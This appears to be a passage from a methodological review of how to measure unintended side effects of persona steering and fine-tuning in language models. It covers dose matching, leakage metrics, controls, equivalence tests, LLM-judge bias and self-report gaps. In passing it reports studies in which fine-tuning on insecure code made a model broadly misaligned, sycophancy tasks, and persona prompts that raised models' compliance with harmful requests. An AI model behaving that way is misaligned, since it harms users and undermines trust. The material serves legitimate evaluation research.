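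A single dose is even less reliable for comparing two methods. Suppose method A makes replies 10 points warmer and lowers accuracy by 1 point, while method B makes them 40 points warmer and lowers accuracy by 4. Method A may look safer only because it changed warmth less. At a dose that also made replies 40 points warmer, it might lower accuracy by 4 points, or by 12. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, varied the doses of a wide range of steering methods on two models and found that side effects generally grew with the target effect. A weak dose will therefore tend to make any method's side effects look small.

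Whether a side effect raises or lowers a score can also depend on the dose. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it was not meant to affect. These gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction, so they depended on the direction and were not just the effect of a small disturbance.

Researchers should plot off-target change against target change, with one point for each dose, and compare interventions at the same target change. They can also search for the dose that gives a chosen effect. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a two-stage search that tries a coarse grid of strengths, then repeatedly halves the most promising interval until the behaviour is within a fixed tolerance of the target. This works if the target effect rises steadily with dose. The final measurement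 should use fresh prompts, because the search tends to select doses that hit the target partly by luck.

To match two interventions with different targets, researchers need a common scale, usually the standard deviation of each score across test prompts in the original model. They might then compare a style intervention that moves style by 1.2 standard deviations with a value intervention that moves values by 1.2. This avoids comparing a weak intervention with a strong one, which is how resource artefacts arise. But nobody knows whether 1.2 standard deviations of warmth changes a persona as much as 1.2 standard deviations of honesty, so researchers should also report the full dose-response curves.

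Sometimes two methods cannot be matched because they have no target effect in common. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), researchers wanted to compare steering models during fine-tuning with steering the original models while they ran. The fine-tuning data showed an unwanted trait, and training on it raised the trait from 4–34% of replies to 89–100%. Steering the original models never brought the trait into the fine-tuned models' range. In such a case researchers can report both curves but cannot say which method leaks less.

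If the curve has a simple shape, its slope can replace the comparison at one matched point. Mukherjee and colleagues studied how a behaviour spreads from one topic to others, and often found a straight-line relationship between the rates on the trained and new topics after converting both to a probit scale. This scale converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 50% to 69% counts about as much as a rise from 93% to 98%. A steeper line means more spread for the same gain on the trained topic, whatever the dose.

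### Measures of leakage

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) summarises an intervention with two numbers. Let y be the original model's score on a dataset, from 0 to 1, and y′ the steered model's score. T is the set of datasets that measure the target, and O is the set of all other datasets.

Effectiveness = (1/|T|) × Σ over T of (y′ − y)/(1 − y)

Entanglement = √[(1/|O|) × Σ over O of (y′ − y)²]

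Effectiveness is the gain divided by the headroom, which is the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Improving from 0.90 to 0.95 and improving from 0.40 to 0.70 both score 0.5, because each closes half the gap. Entanglement is the root mean square of the off-target changes. Siu and colleagues did not divide these changes by headroom, because a one-point change from a baseline of 99% would then count as much as a 100-point change from a baseline of zero.

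Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling, but it also removes their direction. A model that becomes 10 points more sycophantic gets the same entanglement as one that becomes 10 points less so. Averaging also hides where the change happened. With nine off-target datasets, a 30-point drop on one of them gives an entanglement of 10 points, and so does a 10-point change on all nine. Even an intervention with no side effects will have an entanglement above zero, because squared errors don't cancel. If each change has a standard error of 3 points, the entanglement will be about 3.

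Both numbers also depend on how the researchers pick the dose. Siu and colleagues tested a grid of layers and coefficients, discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much, and chose the remaining setting with the best result on the target. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

Blas and colleagues measured leakage among the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered a model towards and away from each trait in ten steps, from no steering to the best dose they had found, and scored all five traits at each step. For each steered trait i and other trait j, they calculated the correlation between the two scores as the dose rose, and averaged the result for steering towards i with the result for steering away from it. If M(i, j) is that average, then

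λ = (1/5) × Σ over i of [(1/4) × Σ over j ≠ i of |M(i, j)|].

They describe λ as the average absolute movement of the other traits per unit of movement in the target trait, but their formula uses correlation, which measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. If openness rises from 3.0 to 4.5 in equal steps while neuroticism rises from 2.00 to 2.05 in equal steps, the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if neuroticism had risen by 1.5. The λ of 0.7 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B therefore do not show that the other traits moved further in Gemma.

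Because λ uses absolute values, it loses the direction of a change, as entanglement does. It also averages the correlations before taking the absolute value, which can hide leakage. Suppose that any strong steering on openness, in either direction, makes the model less conscientious. The correlation between the two traits is then near −1 when openness is steered up and near +1 when it is steered down. These average to about zero, so λ would record almost no leakage even though the steering does general damage.

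Blas and colleagues also excluded trends that were not roughly linear, which removed 44% of the trends for traits they were not steering. Some of the excluded traits may have changed suddenly at a high dose, and leaving those out hides leakage. Others may have stayed flat, and leaving those out makes leakage look more common than it was.

A signed slope avoids most of these problems. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a line to a behaviour's score as the steering coefficient increased, then averaged the slopes over prompts. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the dose range gives the signed total change in points, which can be entered directly in a leakage matrix. Dividing an off-target slope by the target's slope gives the off-target movement per unit of target movement, which λ was meant to capture. A straight line still can't represent a score that rises and then falls.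 Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and rejected a straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected by chance, although the curvature was mostly slight.

### Controls

Fine-tuning a model on warm replies teaches it warmth, but also adds training, introduces new prompts, and exposes it to the other habits of whoever or whatever wrote the replies. A researcher who compares the warm model only with the original will attribute the effects of all these changes to warmth.

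The most informative control is a model fine-tuned on the same data without the manipulated property. For warmth, the control data would keep the same prompts and facts, with the replies rewritten in a neutral tone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control of this kind from research on emergent misalignment. A model trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was largely absent in a second model trained on the same code presented as material for a security course. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so the code alone could not have caused the misalignment.

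A neutral run of the same pipeline shows what the training procedure does when nobody is trying to change the persona. If one model writes warm replies to train another, it writes ordinary replies in the neutral run, and everything else stays the same. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), some scores, including hallucination, rose after any fine-tuning, whether the data were benign or malicious, so the researchers subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code.

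The original model's scores are still worth reporting, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does by comparing models before fine-tuning, after harmful fine-tuning and after benign fine-tuning. Subtracting the neutral run's scores isolates the effect of warmth, but users get the combined effect of warmth and the fine-tuning pipeline, so the developer needs to know if the pipeline itself makes the model less accurate. The comparison with the original also shows whether the neutral run was really neutral, since a supposedly neutral adapter can itself shift the model's values.

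Even irrelevant text can have an effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested whether a financial agent kept to its persona better when the prompt repeated its instructions at every step. The control instead repeated regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. The measured probability of the intended persona was 66.5% when the instructions appeared once, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated instructions. Length and position therefore cannot explain the improvement. However, the boilerplate caused a small but significant disruption on a separate measure of deviation from the persona.

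Researchers also need to repeat each fine-tune with several random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of an adapter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models per condition, all trained on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed, though random sampling of the replies may account for part of the gap. A researcher who trained only one warm model and one neutral model could easily mistake a difference of that size for leakage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds and notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

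For steering, the equivalent of a neutral run is a random direction of the same length. The context-grounding experiment measured how far steering shifted the model's predictions using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. At a dose of 20, the shift was 0.076 for the real direction and 0.041 for a random one, so a random push of the same size would produce more than half of the shift. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed their behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale at 7.5 times the normal dose, while the typical significant side effect of a real direction was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

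A random direction may be too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will be nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the model uses, so it may have little effect for that reason alone. Yang and colleagues instead shuffled the "warm" and "not warm" labels on their training examples, then calculated the steering direction in the usual way. The resulting direction isn't meant to represent anything, but it comes from real differences between the model's activations.

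### "Not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

A small test can miss a large change, so a statistically nonsignificant result does not show that an intervention left a component unchanged, though researchers often conclude that it does. In the context-grounding experiment, the model's MMLU score fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, a drop that was not significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 1. The data are therefore compatible with no loss of knowledge, but also with a loss more than twice the observed 2.3 points.

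An average can also show no significant change because opposite changes cancel out. FinPersona-Bench pooled its three personas and found no significant difference between repeated instructions and boilerplate in how far the agent deviated from its persona (p = 0.72). But the instructions had large effects in opposite directions for different personas.

Singh (2026) writes in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that "Detection is not certification". To certify that nothing important changed, researchers first declare a margin, the smallest change that would matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase of at least that size and one to rule out such a decrease. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

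Suppose researchers train one model for style and another for values, and get these changes relative to the neutral run, in standard deviations:

| Intervention | Style | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Style training | 1.60 | 0.08 |
| Value training | 0.05 | 1.20 |

If each figure in the table has a standard error of 0.10, the results do not establish a double dissociation, even though both off-target changes are well below 0.2, the smallest change that matters. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.10, or about 0.16, on either side of each estimate. The effect of style training on values could therefore be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.24, and the effect of value training on style anywhere from −0.11 to 0.21. Neither change is significantly different from zero, so the experiment has not shown leakage, but both intervals extend past 0.2, so it has not shown independence either.

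With a standard error of 0.06, the intervals become −0.02 to 0.18 and −0.05 to 0.15. Both now lie inside the margin, so the researchers can say that any leakage at these doses is too small to matter. Reducing the standard error from 0.10 to 0.06 takes (0.10/0.06)², or about 2.8, times as many independent observations, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number.

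Even that sample size would often be too small. If the true effects were exactly 0.08 and 0.05, a new experiment with a standard error of 0.06 would certify the first about 64% of the time, the second about 80% of the time, and both only about half the time. Raising the chance for the first alone to 80% would require a standard error of about 0.048, and therefore 4.3 times as many observations as the original experiment.

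The observations also have to be independent, and more test prompts do not reduce uncertainty that comes from training. Suppose models trained with different seeds vary by 0.10 standard deviations, and researchers train three style models and three neutral ones. The standard error of the difference is then at least √(2 × 0.10²/3), or 0.08, however many prompts they use. To get it below 0.06, they need six models of each kind.

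What researchers can do cheaply is give every model the same prompts and compare the answers prompt by prompt. For questions with right and wrong answers, Singh gives the number needed for an 80% chance of certification when there is no true difference:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m]²

Here m is the margin and p is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Singh estimated p from published comparisons between language models and their compressed copies. For MMLU it was typically 14%, so showing that a change is smaller than 2 percentage points takes 2,164 questions. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would raise that to 7,727. With paired answers, halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number of questions to 8,656.

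In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. A persona-trained model with an unchanged MMLU score may likewise have lost some facts and gained others.

Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, based on how large a difference would matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the narrowest margin that each result would pass, and notes that this only rules out effects larger than that margin. In one replication with 33 observations, the margin was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

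A margin in standard deviations can be too generous for values. If an assistant gives harmful advice in 5% of cases and training raises this to 9%, the change is only 0.18 standard deviations. Under the 0.2 rule, the assistant's values would count as unchanged, although harmful advice has nearly doubled. A margin in percentage points, set separately for each kind of choice, would be safer.

Equivalence testing can also identify changes that are real but unimportant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points. Four models had statistically significant gaps, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

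Researchers who test for leakage in 20 places at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if there is none, so they need to correct for the number of tests. A claim of independence does not need this correction, because every off-target effect must pass its equivalence test and each extra test makes the claim harder to establish.

### Criteria from single-case neuropsychology

Neuropsychologists had the same problem with individual patients, because a "normal" score usually means only that the test found no significant deficit. The conventional criteria for a dissociation were that the patient be impaired on Task X and normal on Task Y. In *Wanted*, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003) added a requirement that the patient's scores on X and Y differ significantly from each other.

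As in Davies's example, the danger is noise near the cutoff. If a patient's true ability on both tasks lies exactly at the cutoff and the measurement errors are independent, the patient will pass one task and fail the other half the time. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, simulated such patients and found very high error rates for the conventional criteria. The error rates were acceptable when the criteria also required the difference between a patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the differences in healthy controls.

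Crawford and colleagues also objected to treating a small control group as if it were the whole population. In an experiment on language models, the neutral runs are the control group, and there are usually few of them. With five neutral runs, a single warm model's score must be about 3.0 sample standard deviations from their average to differ significantly at the 5% level. The usual threshold of 1.96 assumes the researchers know the population's true average and spread.

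In the worked example, style training moved style by 1.52 standard deviations more than it moved values. Each change has a standard error of 0.10, so if the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.14 and is nearly 11 standard errors from zero. For value training, the corresponding difference is about 8 standard errors from zero. The smaller experiment therefore easily passes the test that Crawford and colleagues added, even though it fails the equivalence test.

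*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that a significant difference between tasks is the only logically necessary part of the criteria, and that using it alone makes real dissociations easier to detect. This is reasonable for testing whether two abilities are separable at all. It is not enough for a developer who wants to know whether a warmer assistant has kept its values, because the changes in warmth and values can differ greatly even when both are large.

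The equivalence test alone is not enough either. Suppose a weak intervention changes style by 0.22 and values by 0.15, with standard errors of 0.03. The change in style is significant, and the 90% interval for values, 0.10 to 0.20, just fits inside the equivalence margin. But the two changes do not differ significantly, so the intervention may have shifted everything a little. A convincing claim of selective change has to pass both the equivalence test and a test of the difference between the two changes.

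## Measuring each component without measuring another by mistake

Both of these tests assume that each score measures the right component. Researchers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to score the replies. If the judge gives replies higher marks for values because they are warmly worded, a change in tone will look as if it also changed the persona's values, and more data will only make this false result look more certain.

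### Instruments for the four components

Guessing inflates a knowledge score. On a four-option exam, a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 70% means it knows about 60%.

Style can lower a model's score on a knowledge test without any loss of knowledge. A scoring program that accepts only the letter B may reject "Ooh, good one! I'd go with the second option." Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran into formatting problems when they tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. On four benchmarks that required free-form answers to match a key exactly, their model rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 with an earlier project's, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects. Researchers can reduce this problem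 by counting answers the program can't read separately from wrong ones.

Even a real drop in a model's MMLU score after fine-tuning may not mean that it lost facts, because it may know as much as before but reason less well. Desai and colleagues found knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hard to tell apart, since one ability score per model predicted its answers about as well as separate scores for the two.

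Researchers usually measure belief as the share of a model's correct answers to neutral questions that it maintains when challenged. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 neutral questions correctly and maintains 60 of those answers under challenge. After fine-tuning, it answers 60 correctly and maintains 45. It maintains 75% of its correct answers both times, so only its knowledge has changed. A researcher who divided by all 100 questions would wrongly report that belief fell 15 points, from 60% to 45%.

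A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on this test, so the test should also include challenges in which the user is right and offers evidence. The result can also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a sycophancy task based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, once after a questionnaire and once in a fresh conversation, with the other settings matched. For a given model, how much it conformed in each setting after the questionnaire did not predict how much it conformed in the same setting without it (the correlation was −0.02).

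Style researchers often use a text classifier to estimate how likely a reply is to belong to a given style. If the warm replies in its training data are mostly about family and the neutral ones mostly about tax, the classifier may learn to detect talk of family rather than warmth. Researchers can check for this with matched-content pairs, in which two replies give the same advice in different tones. A warmth classifier should separate the two replies. It should also give similar scores to replies that share a tone but give different advice.

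Counting words is more transparent but can also mislead. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) counted phrases that usually signal a refusal. Human raters tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the measure.

To test values, researchers can use a forced trade-off or an observed choice. In a forced trade-off, the model picks between two stated options that serve different aims, and the order or wording of the options may affect its choice. In an observed choice, the model does a task, such as writing a message to a father who took antibiotics for his flu, and the researcher checks whether the message warns that antibiotics don't work against flu. This is closer to ordinary use, but a model that lacks this knowledge will leave the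 warning out whatever its values. The researcher should therefore supply the relevant knowledge in the prompt or count only cases in which the model already has it.

BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, can measure reasoning ability by mistake. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. An intervention that only damaged reasoning could therefore make the model look more prejudiced.

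### Hedging, warmth, politics and honesty

Some behaviours could reflect either of two components, such as style or belief. For example, warmth training might lead a model to write "antibiotics might not be the best option for a virus" where it used to write "antibiotics do not kill viruses". If the model still gives a 99% probability that antibiotics don't kill viruses, and still advises against taking them, the hedging is stylistic. If the probability has fallen to 70%, or the model now suggests taking antibiotics just in case, its belief has weakened.

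The result depends on whether the researcher classes hedging as style or belief. If an intervention on style makes hedged replies 20 points more common, a researcher who classes hedging as style will report a larger target effect, while one who classes it as belief will report 20 points of leakage. Ong and colleagues found that steering a model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, which could also be read as either a target effect or leakage.

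LLM judges are poorly suited to determining whether a model's hedging reflects belief. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish a claim's scope (how many situations it covers) from its strength (how firmly it is asserted for each). All seven judges they tested were better at detecting changes in scope than in strength. A researcher who wants to know whether hedging reflects belief should ask the model for probabilities or have it make a decision.

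Warmth can be a style or a value. An assistant with a warm style can write the father a tender message and still include the warning, but one that drops the warning to keep him happy has put his feelings ahead of his health. To separate the two, an editor can rewrite the warm replies in a neutral tone without changing the advice. If the rewritten replies give the same advice as the original model's replies, only the style has changed.

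A political opinion usually combines a belief with a value. Someone may oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it destroys jobs, or because they care more about keeping prices low than about raising low pay. A researcher can first ask a model how a higher minimum wage affects jobs, then tell it what effect to assume and ask for a policy recommendation. If two versions of a model recommend different policies at first but agree once they are told to assume the same effect, the difference was in their beliefs.

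Studies of models' internal activations have not yet shown whether a model's political opinions work like beliefs or like values. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) fed models statements typical of various political and ethical views. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the political views had the most activations unique to one view (2.1% to 5.5% of the total), while the ethical views shared the most (17.6%). The model evidently distinguishes political texts well, but it was reading other people's statements, so the result does not show how its own political opinions work.

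Political opinions are also easy to miss. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave models personas and measured each one through surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. They scored inconsistency from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (evenly split). Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.07 for happy and sad personas but 0.40 for political ones. Political stance was especially hard to detect in single-question chats, which covered subjects such as work, family and television. A researcher who finds no political change in ordinary chat may have asked questions that don't elicit political opinions.

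Honesty can be a value or a habit of speech. A model can learn to write "to be honest" and to admit small doubts without learning to tell the truth when it will disappoint the user or reveal that the model failed at its task. Only situations like these test honesty as a value. Kocielnik and colleagues included an "honesty" task, but it measured how models stated and revised their confidence, which is closer to belief as defined here. Experiments that measure different things under the name "honesty" could therefore reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other.

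No experiment can show which label is correct, because the labels are definitions. Researchers should choose them before seeing the results and give the ambiguous behaviours their own columns in the leakage matrix, so that readers who prefer another classification can redo the calculations.

### When style changes the judge

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that style affects LLM judges. The study added an apology and a refusal to the start of replies to safety-related prompts and left the rest unchanged, so a reply could decline to help and then provide everything the user wanted. Eleven judges had to decide whether the original or the altered reply was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku by 67. Command R preferred the original by 49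 points, while Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Using a panel of judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. All 11 judges are now old, and newer ones may be less affected by the apology.

More recent work still treats tone as a risk. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for bias towards an emotional tone and towards replies that flatter the user. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 LLM judges and seven people compared two replies, and all the judges and people that saw a difference in warmth rated reply A warmer. Fifteen of the 21 judges preferred A overall, but four of the seven people preferred B. Reply A was also cut short, and a single case can't show how often judges and people disagree like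 this.

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences ratings of another. In LLM judges, the effect isn't limited to style. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted its assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges assess one criterion at a time to limit such effects. That seems sensible, but a judge that scores only values still reads the whole response, so warm wording could still affect its score.

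The choice of judge also matters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten judges on whether answers to questions were correct. Switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and using more detailed prompts lowered it by up to 28.9. Researchers must therefore use the same judge and prompt to score replies from before and after an intervention. This removes differences between judges, but scores will still be biased if the judge favors or penalizes the style that the intervention changed.

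Matched-content pairs, which give the same advice in different styles, can measure how much style affects a judge's score for values. For example, warmth training might raise that score by 6 points. If adding the same kind of warm wording to the original model's replies, without changing the advice, raises the score by 5 points, only about 1 point is left for a real change in values, and even that may be noise. Researchers can instead rewrite all the replies in a neutral tone before judging them, and check that the rewriting has not removed any warnings or facts.

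### Self-description and behaviour

An easier way to measure a persona is to give the model a questionnaire. But the model writes its answers in character, so an intervention may change only how it answers the questionnaire.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found little or no link between how agreeable models said they were and how sycophantically they behaved, although the two go together in people. This may be because personality questionnaires made for humans don't suit chatbots. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers were highly consistent. To compare them with behaviour, Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary prompts.

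The self-descriptions still barely matched the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09 across five traits. The human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of LLM judges, so the raters were not just guessing. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation between self-description and human rating was −0.14. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12). With only 25 models, each of these figures is uncertain.

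Checking one automated measure against another can be misleading. Contreras found that self-description of responsiveness, which roughly means being an engaged and adaptable assistant, correlated 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was significant (p = 0.04) without correcting for tests of several traits. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have thought it worked fairly well.

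More specific questions can predict behaviour better. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about their intentions and attitudes in the task they were about to do, for example whether they intended to play a card game carefully. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behaviour averaged 0.40 across three tasks, while broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. But a model that has just described itself as independent may act that way because the description is still in its context. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while for the confidence task it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Giving the models personas usually made their self-descriptions steadier, but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

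Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built the 11 behavioural tests in *ActTraitBench* and checked them on people first. In each test, the participant reads a short scenario, answers with a number from 0 to 99 (such as how many points to give someone) and explains the choice in about 50 words. An LLM judge turns the answer into a trait score from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only scenarios whose scores correlated with people's answers to a standard Big Five questionnaire. Nine of the tests had 94 participants and the other two had 47. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, but they would probably be weaker with new participants, because the researchers had revised or replaced the scenarios that failed.

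The size of the gap between self-description and behaviour is the average squared difference between the two scores,

G = (1/5) × Σ over traits of (K − D)²,

where K is the questionnaire score for a trait and D is the score from decisions. The researchers averaged G over three runs. The human figure was 0.445, and the 14 models ranged from 0.189 to 2.170. A small gap does not always mean consistency. The lowest figure belonged to the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, whose scores on both measures mostly stayed near the middle of the scale.

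Yang and colleagues then told each model to be high on a trait (a target of 4) or low (a target of 2). For 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target than questionnaire answers were. DeepSeek V4 Pro missed by 0.12 on average in the questionnaire and by 0.55 in its decisions. This is evidence that persona prompts change self-description more than behaviour, but the comparison favours the questionnaire. If the two measures correlate at 0.5 in people, someone one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire should be only half a standard deviation above in their decisions. A fairer target for the decisions would be the average decision score of people who scored 4 on the questionnaire.

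*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) separates a persona's voice from its values. One score, persona adoption, measures how firmly a model identifies and speaks as the persona, including after a request to step out of character. The other, value drift, depends mostly on whether the model refuses harmful requests and how it answers moral questions. The researchers used four methods to turn GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and each version introduced itself as Voldemort.

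| Method | Persona adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that ties the persona to a marker in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Asking these models who they are would not have revealed most of the differences between them. The prompt's wording also mattered. "You are Lord Voldemort", with no instruction to answer in character, produced an adoption score of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. A persona called Spiral, known for its distinctive voice, scored 0.81 for adoption, yet GPT-4o still refused all 40 harmful requests. A second judge model gave nearly the same adoption scores, and its value drift scores differed by at most 0.06. The phrasing of the test questions had a much larger effect than the choice of judge. On one item, a leading question produced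 a score of 0.80 and an open one produced 0.00.

These results show that a model can adopt a voice without the values that go with it. None of Berczi and colleagues' models combined high value drift with low persona adoption, and they describe this as no behaviour change without identity adoption. That description is too strong, because all their interventions were meant to install a character and none were meant to change values alone.

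Their value-drift score also covers only part of what "values" means here. It measures movement towards harm, so a persona that began to put scientific rigour ahead of the user's comfort could score zero. One of its six parts measures whether the persona claims knowledge it shouldn't have, as when Voldemort claims to know modern Python. That part could equally be a test of belief or of staying in character.

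### Real items and fabricated twins

A persona can also hide what the model knows. Companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, including people who have never heard of a product, but the model itself may know the product well. Asking the persona whether it knows the product doesn't help, because the model answers in character.

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (October 2026) tested for hidden knowledge by pairing each of 178 obscure real items, such as food additives and brands, with an invented name of similar form. For example, they paired the supplement psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the tested models claimed to recognise. Each persona then rated the real item and its invented twin from 1 to 7. A persona's general enthusiasm should affect both ratings equally, so the difference between them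 should reflect the model's knowledge of the real item, or at least its familiarity with the name.

In a separate check, two models played personas who had supposedly never heard of the real items, and neither model claimed to know one in 96 questions each. But across five models, real items with a good record were rated 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), even though the prompt said the persona had never heard of the real items. This suggests that the models' knowledge still affected their ratings.

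For items with a bad record the average difference was only 0.08, which might suggest that the models had ignored what they knew. But the average concealed two opposite effects. When the rating concerned the known hazard itself, such as the safety of a household chemical, real items scored 0.36 points below their twins. When it was less direct, such as willingness to buy from a company, they scored 0.44 above. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects with

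F = (d₊ + d₋)/2 and S = (d₊ − d₋)/2,

where d₊ and d₋ are the average differences for items with good and bad records. F captures a general preference for real names, and S captures sensitivity to the facts. For household chemicals, d₊ was 0.285 and d₋ was −0.565, so F was −0.140 and S was 0.425. The facts mattered more than familiarity there. This reading assumes that good and bad facts have effects of equal size and that familiarity adds the same amount to both kinds of item.

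The same design would suit a dissociation experiment. Suppose the original model rates real items with good records at 4.5 and their twins at 4.0. If an enthusiastic persona rates them at 5.5 and 5.0, the half-point gap remains and only the response style has changed. If the persona rates both at 5.0, the model's knowledge has stopped affecting its ratings, and neutral questions can show whether the knowledge is still there.

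The twins are not perfect controls. With no persona, models rated the twins of good items 0.79 points above the twins of bad ones, so the invented names carried some hint of quality. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between real and fabricated items may come from the form of the names. They also had no human participants who did not know the items, so they can't say how far the simulated answers were from real people's.

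### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The standard check for all these problems is the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Researchers measure several traits, each by several different methods, and tabulate the correlations between all the scores. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomics, adds that the highest values should be the reliabilities, meaning how well each measure agrees with itself when repeated.

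Suppose researchers measure warmth and honesty in 40 fine-tuned versions of a model, using both a questionnaire and an LLM judge. These invented correlations show a good outcome and a bad one.

| Pair of scores | Agreement follows the trait | Agreement follows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15 | 0.10 |

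In the right-hand column, models that describe themselves as warm on the questionnaire also describe themselves as honest, and the judge also rates the models it considers warm as honest. But the two methods give different results for which models are warm. An experiment using these instruments would show leakage between warmth and honesty even if there were none.

Published results often resemble the right-hand column. Desai and colleagues examined whether benchmarks ranked models similarly because they measured the same concept or because they used the same scoring format. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, shared format strongly predicted agreement (coefficient 0.53) and shared concept did not (−0.06). When they distinguished three formats, both mattered, but format mattered about twice as much. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two programs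 that estimate psychological traits from text had an average correlation of only 0.06 on the same trait. Correlations between different traits were just as low, so the poor agreement did not come from measuring one trait as another.

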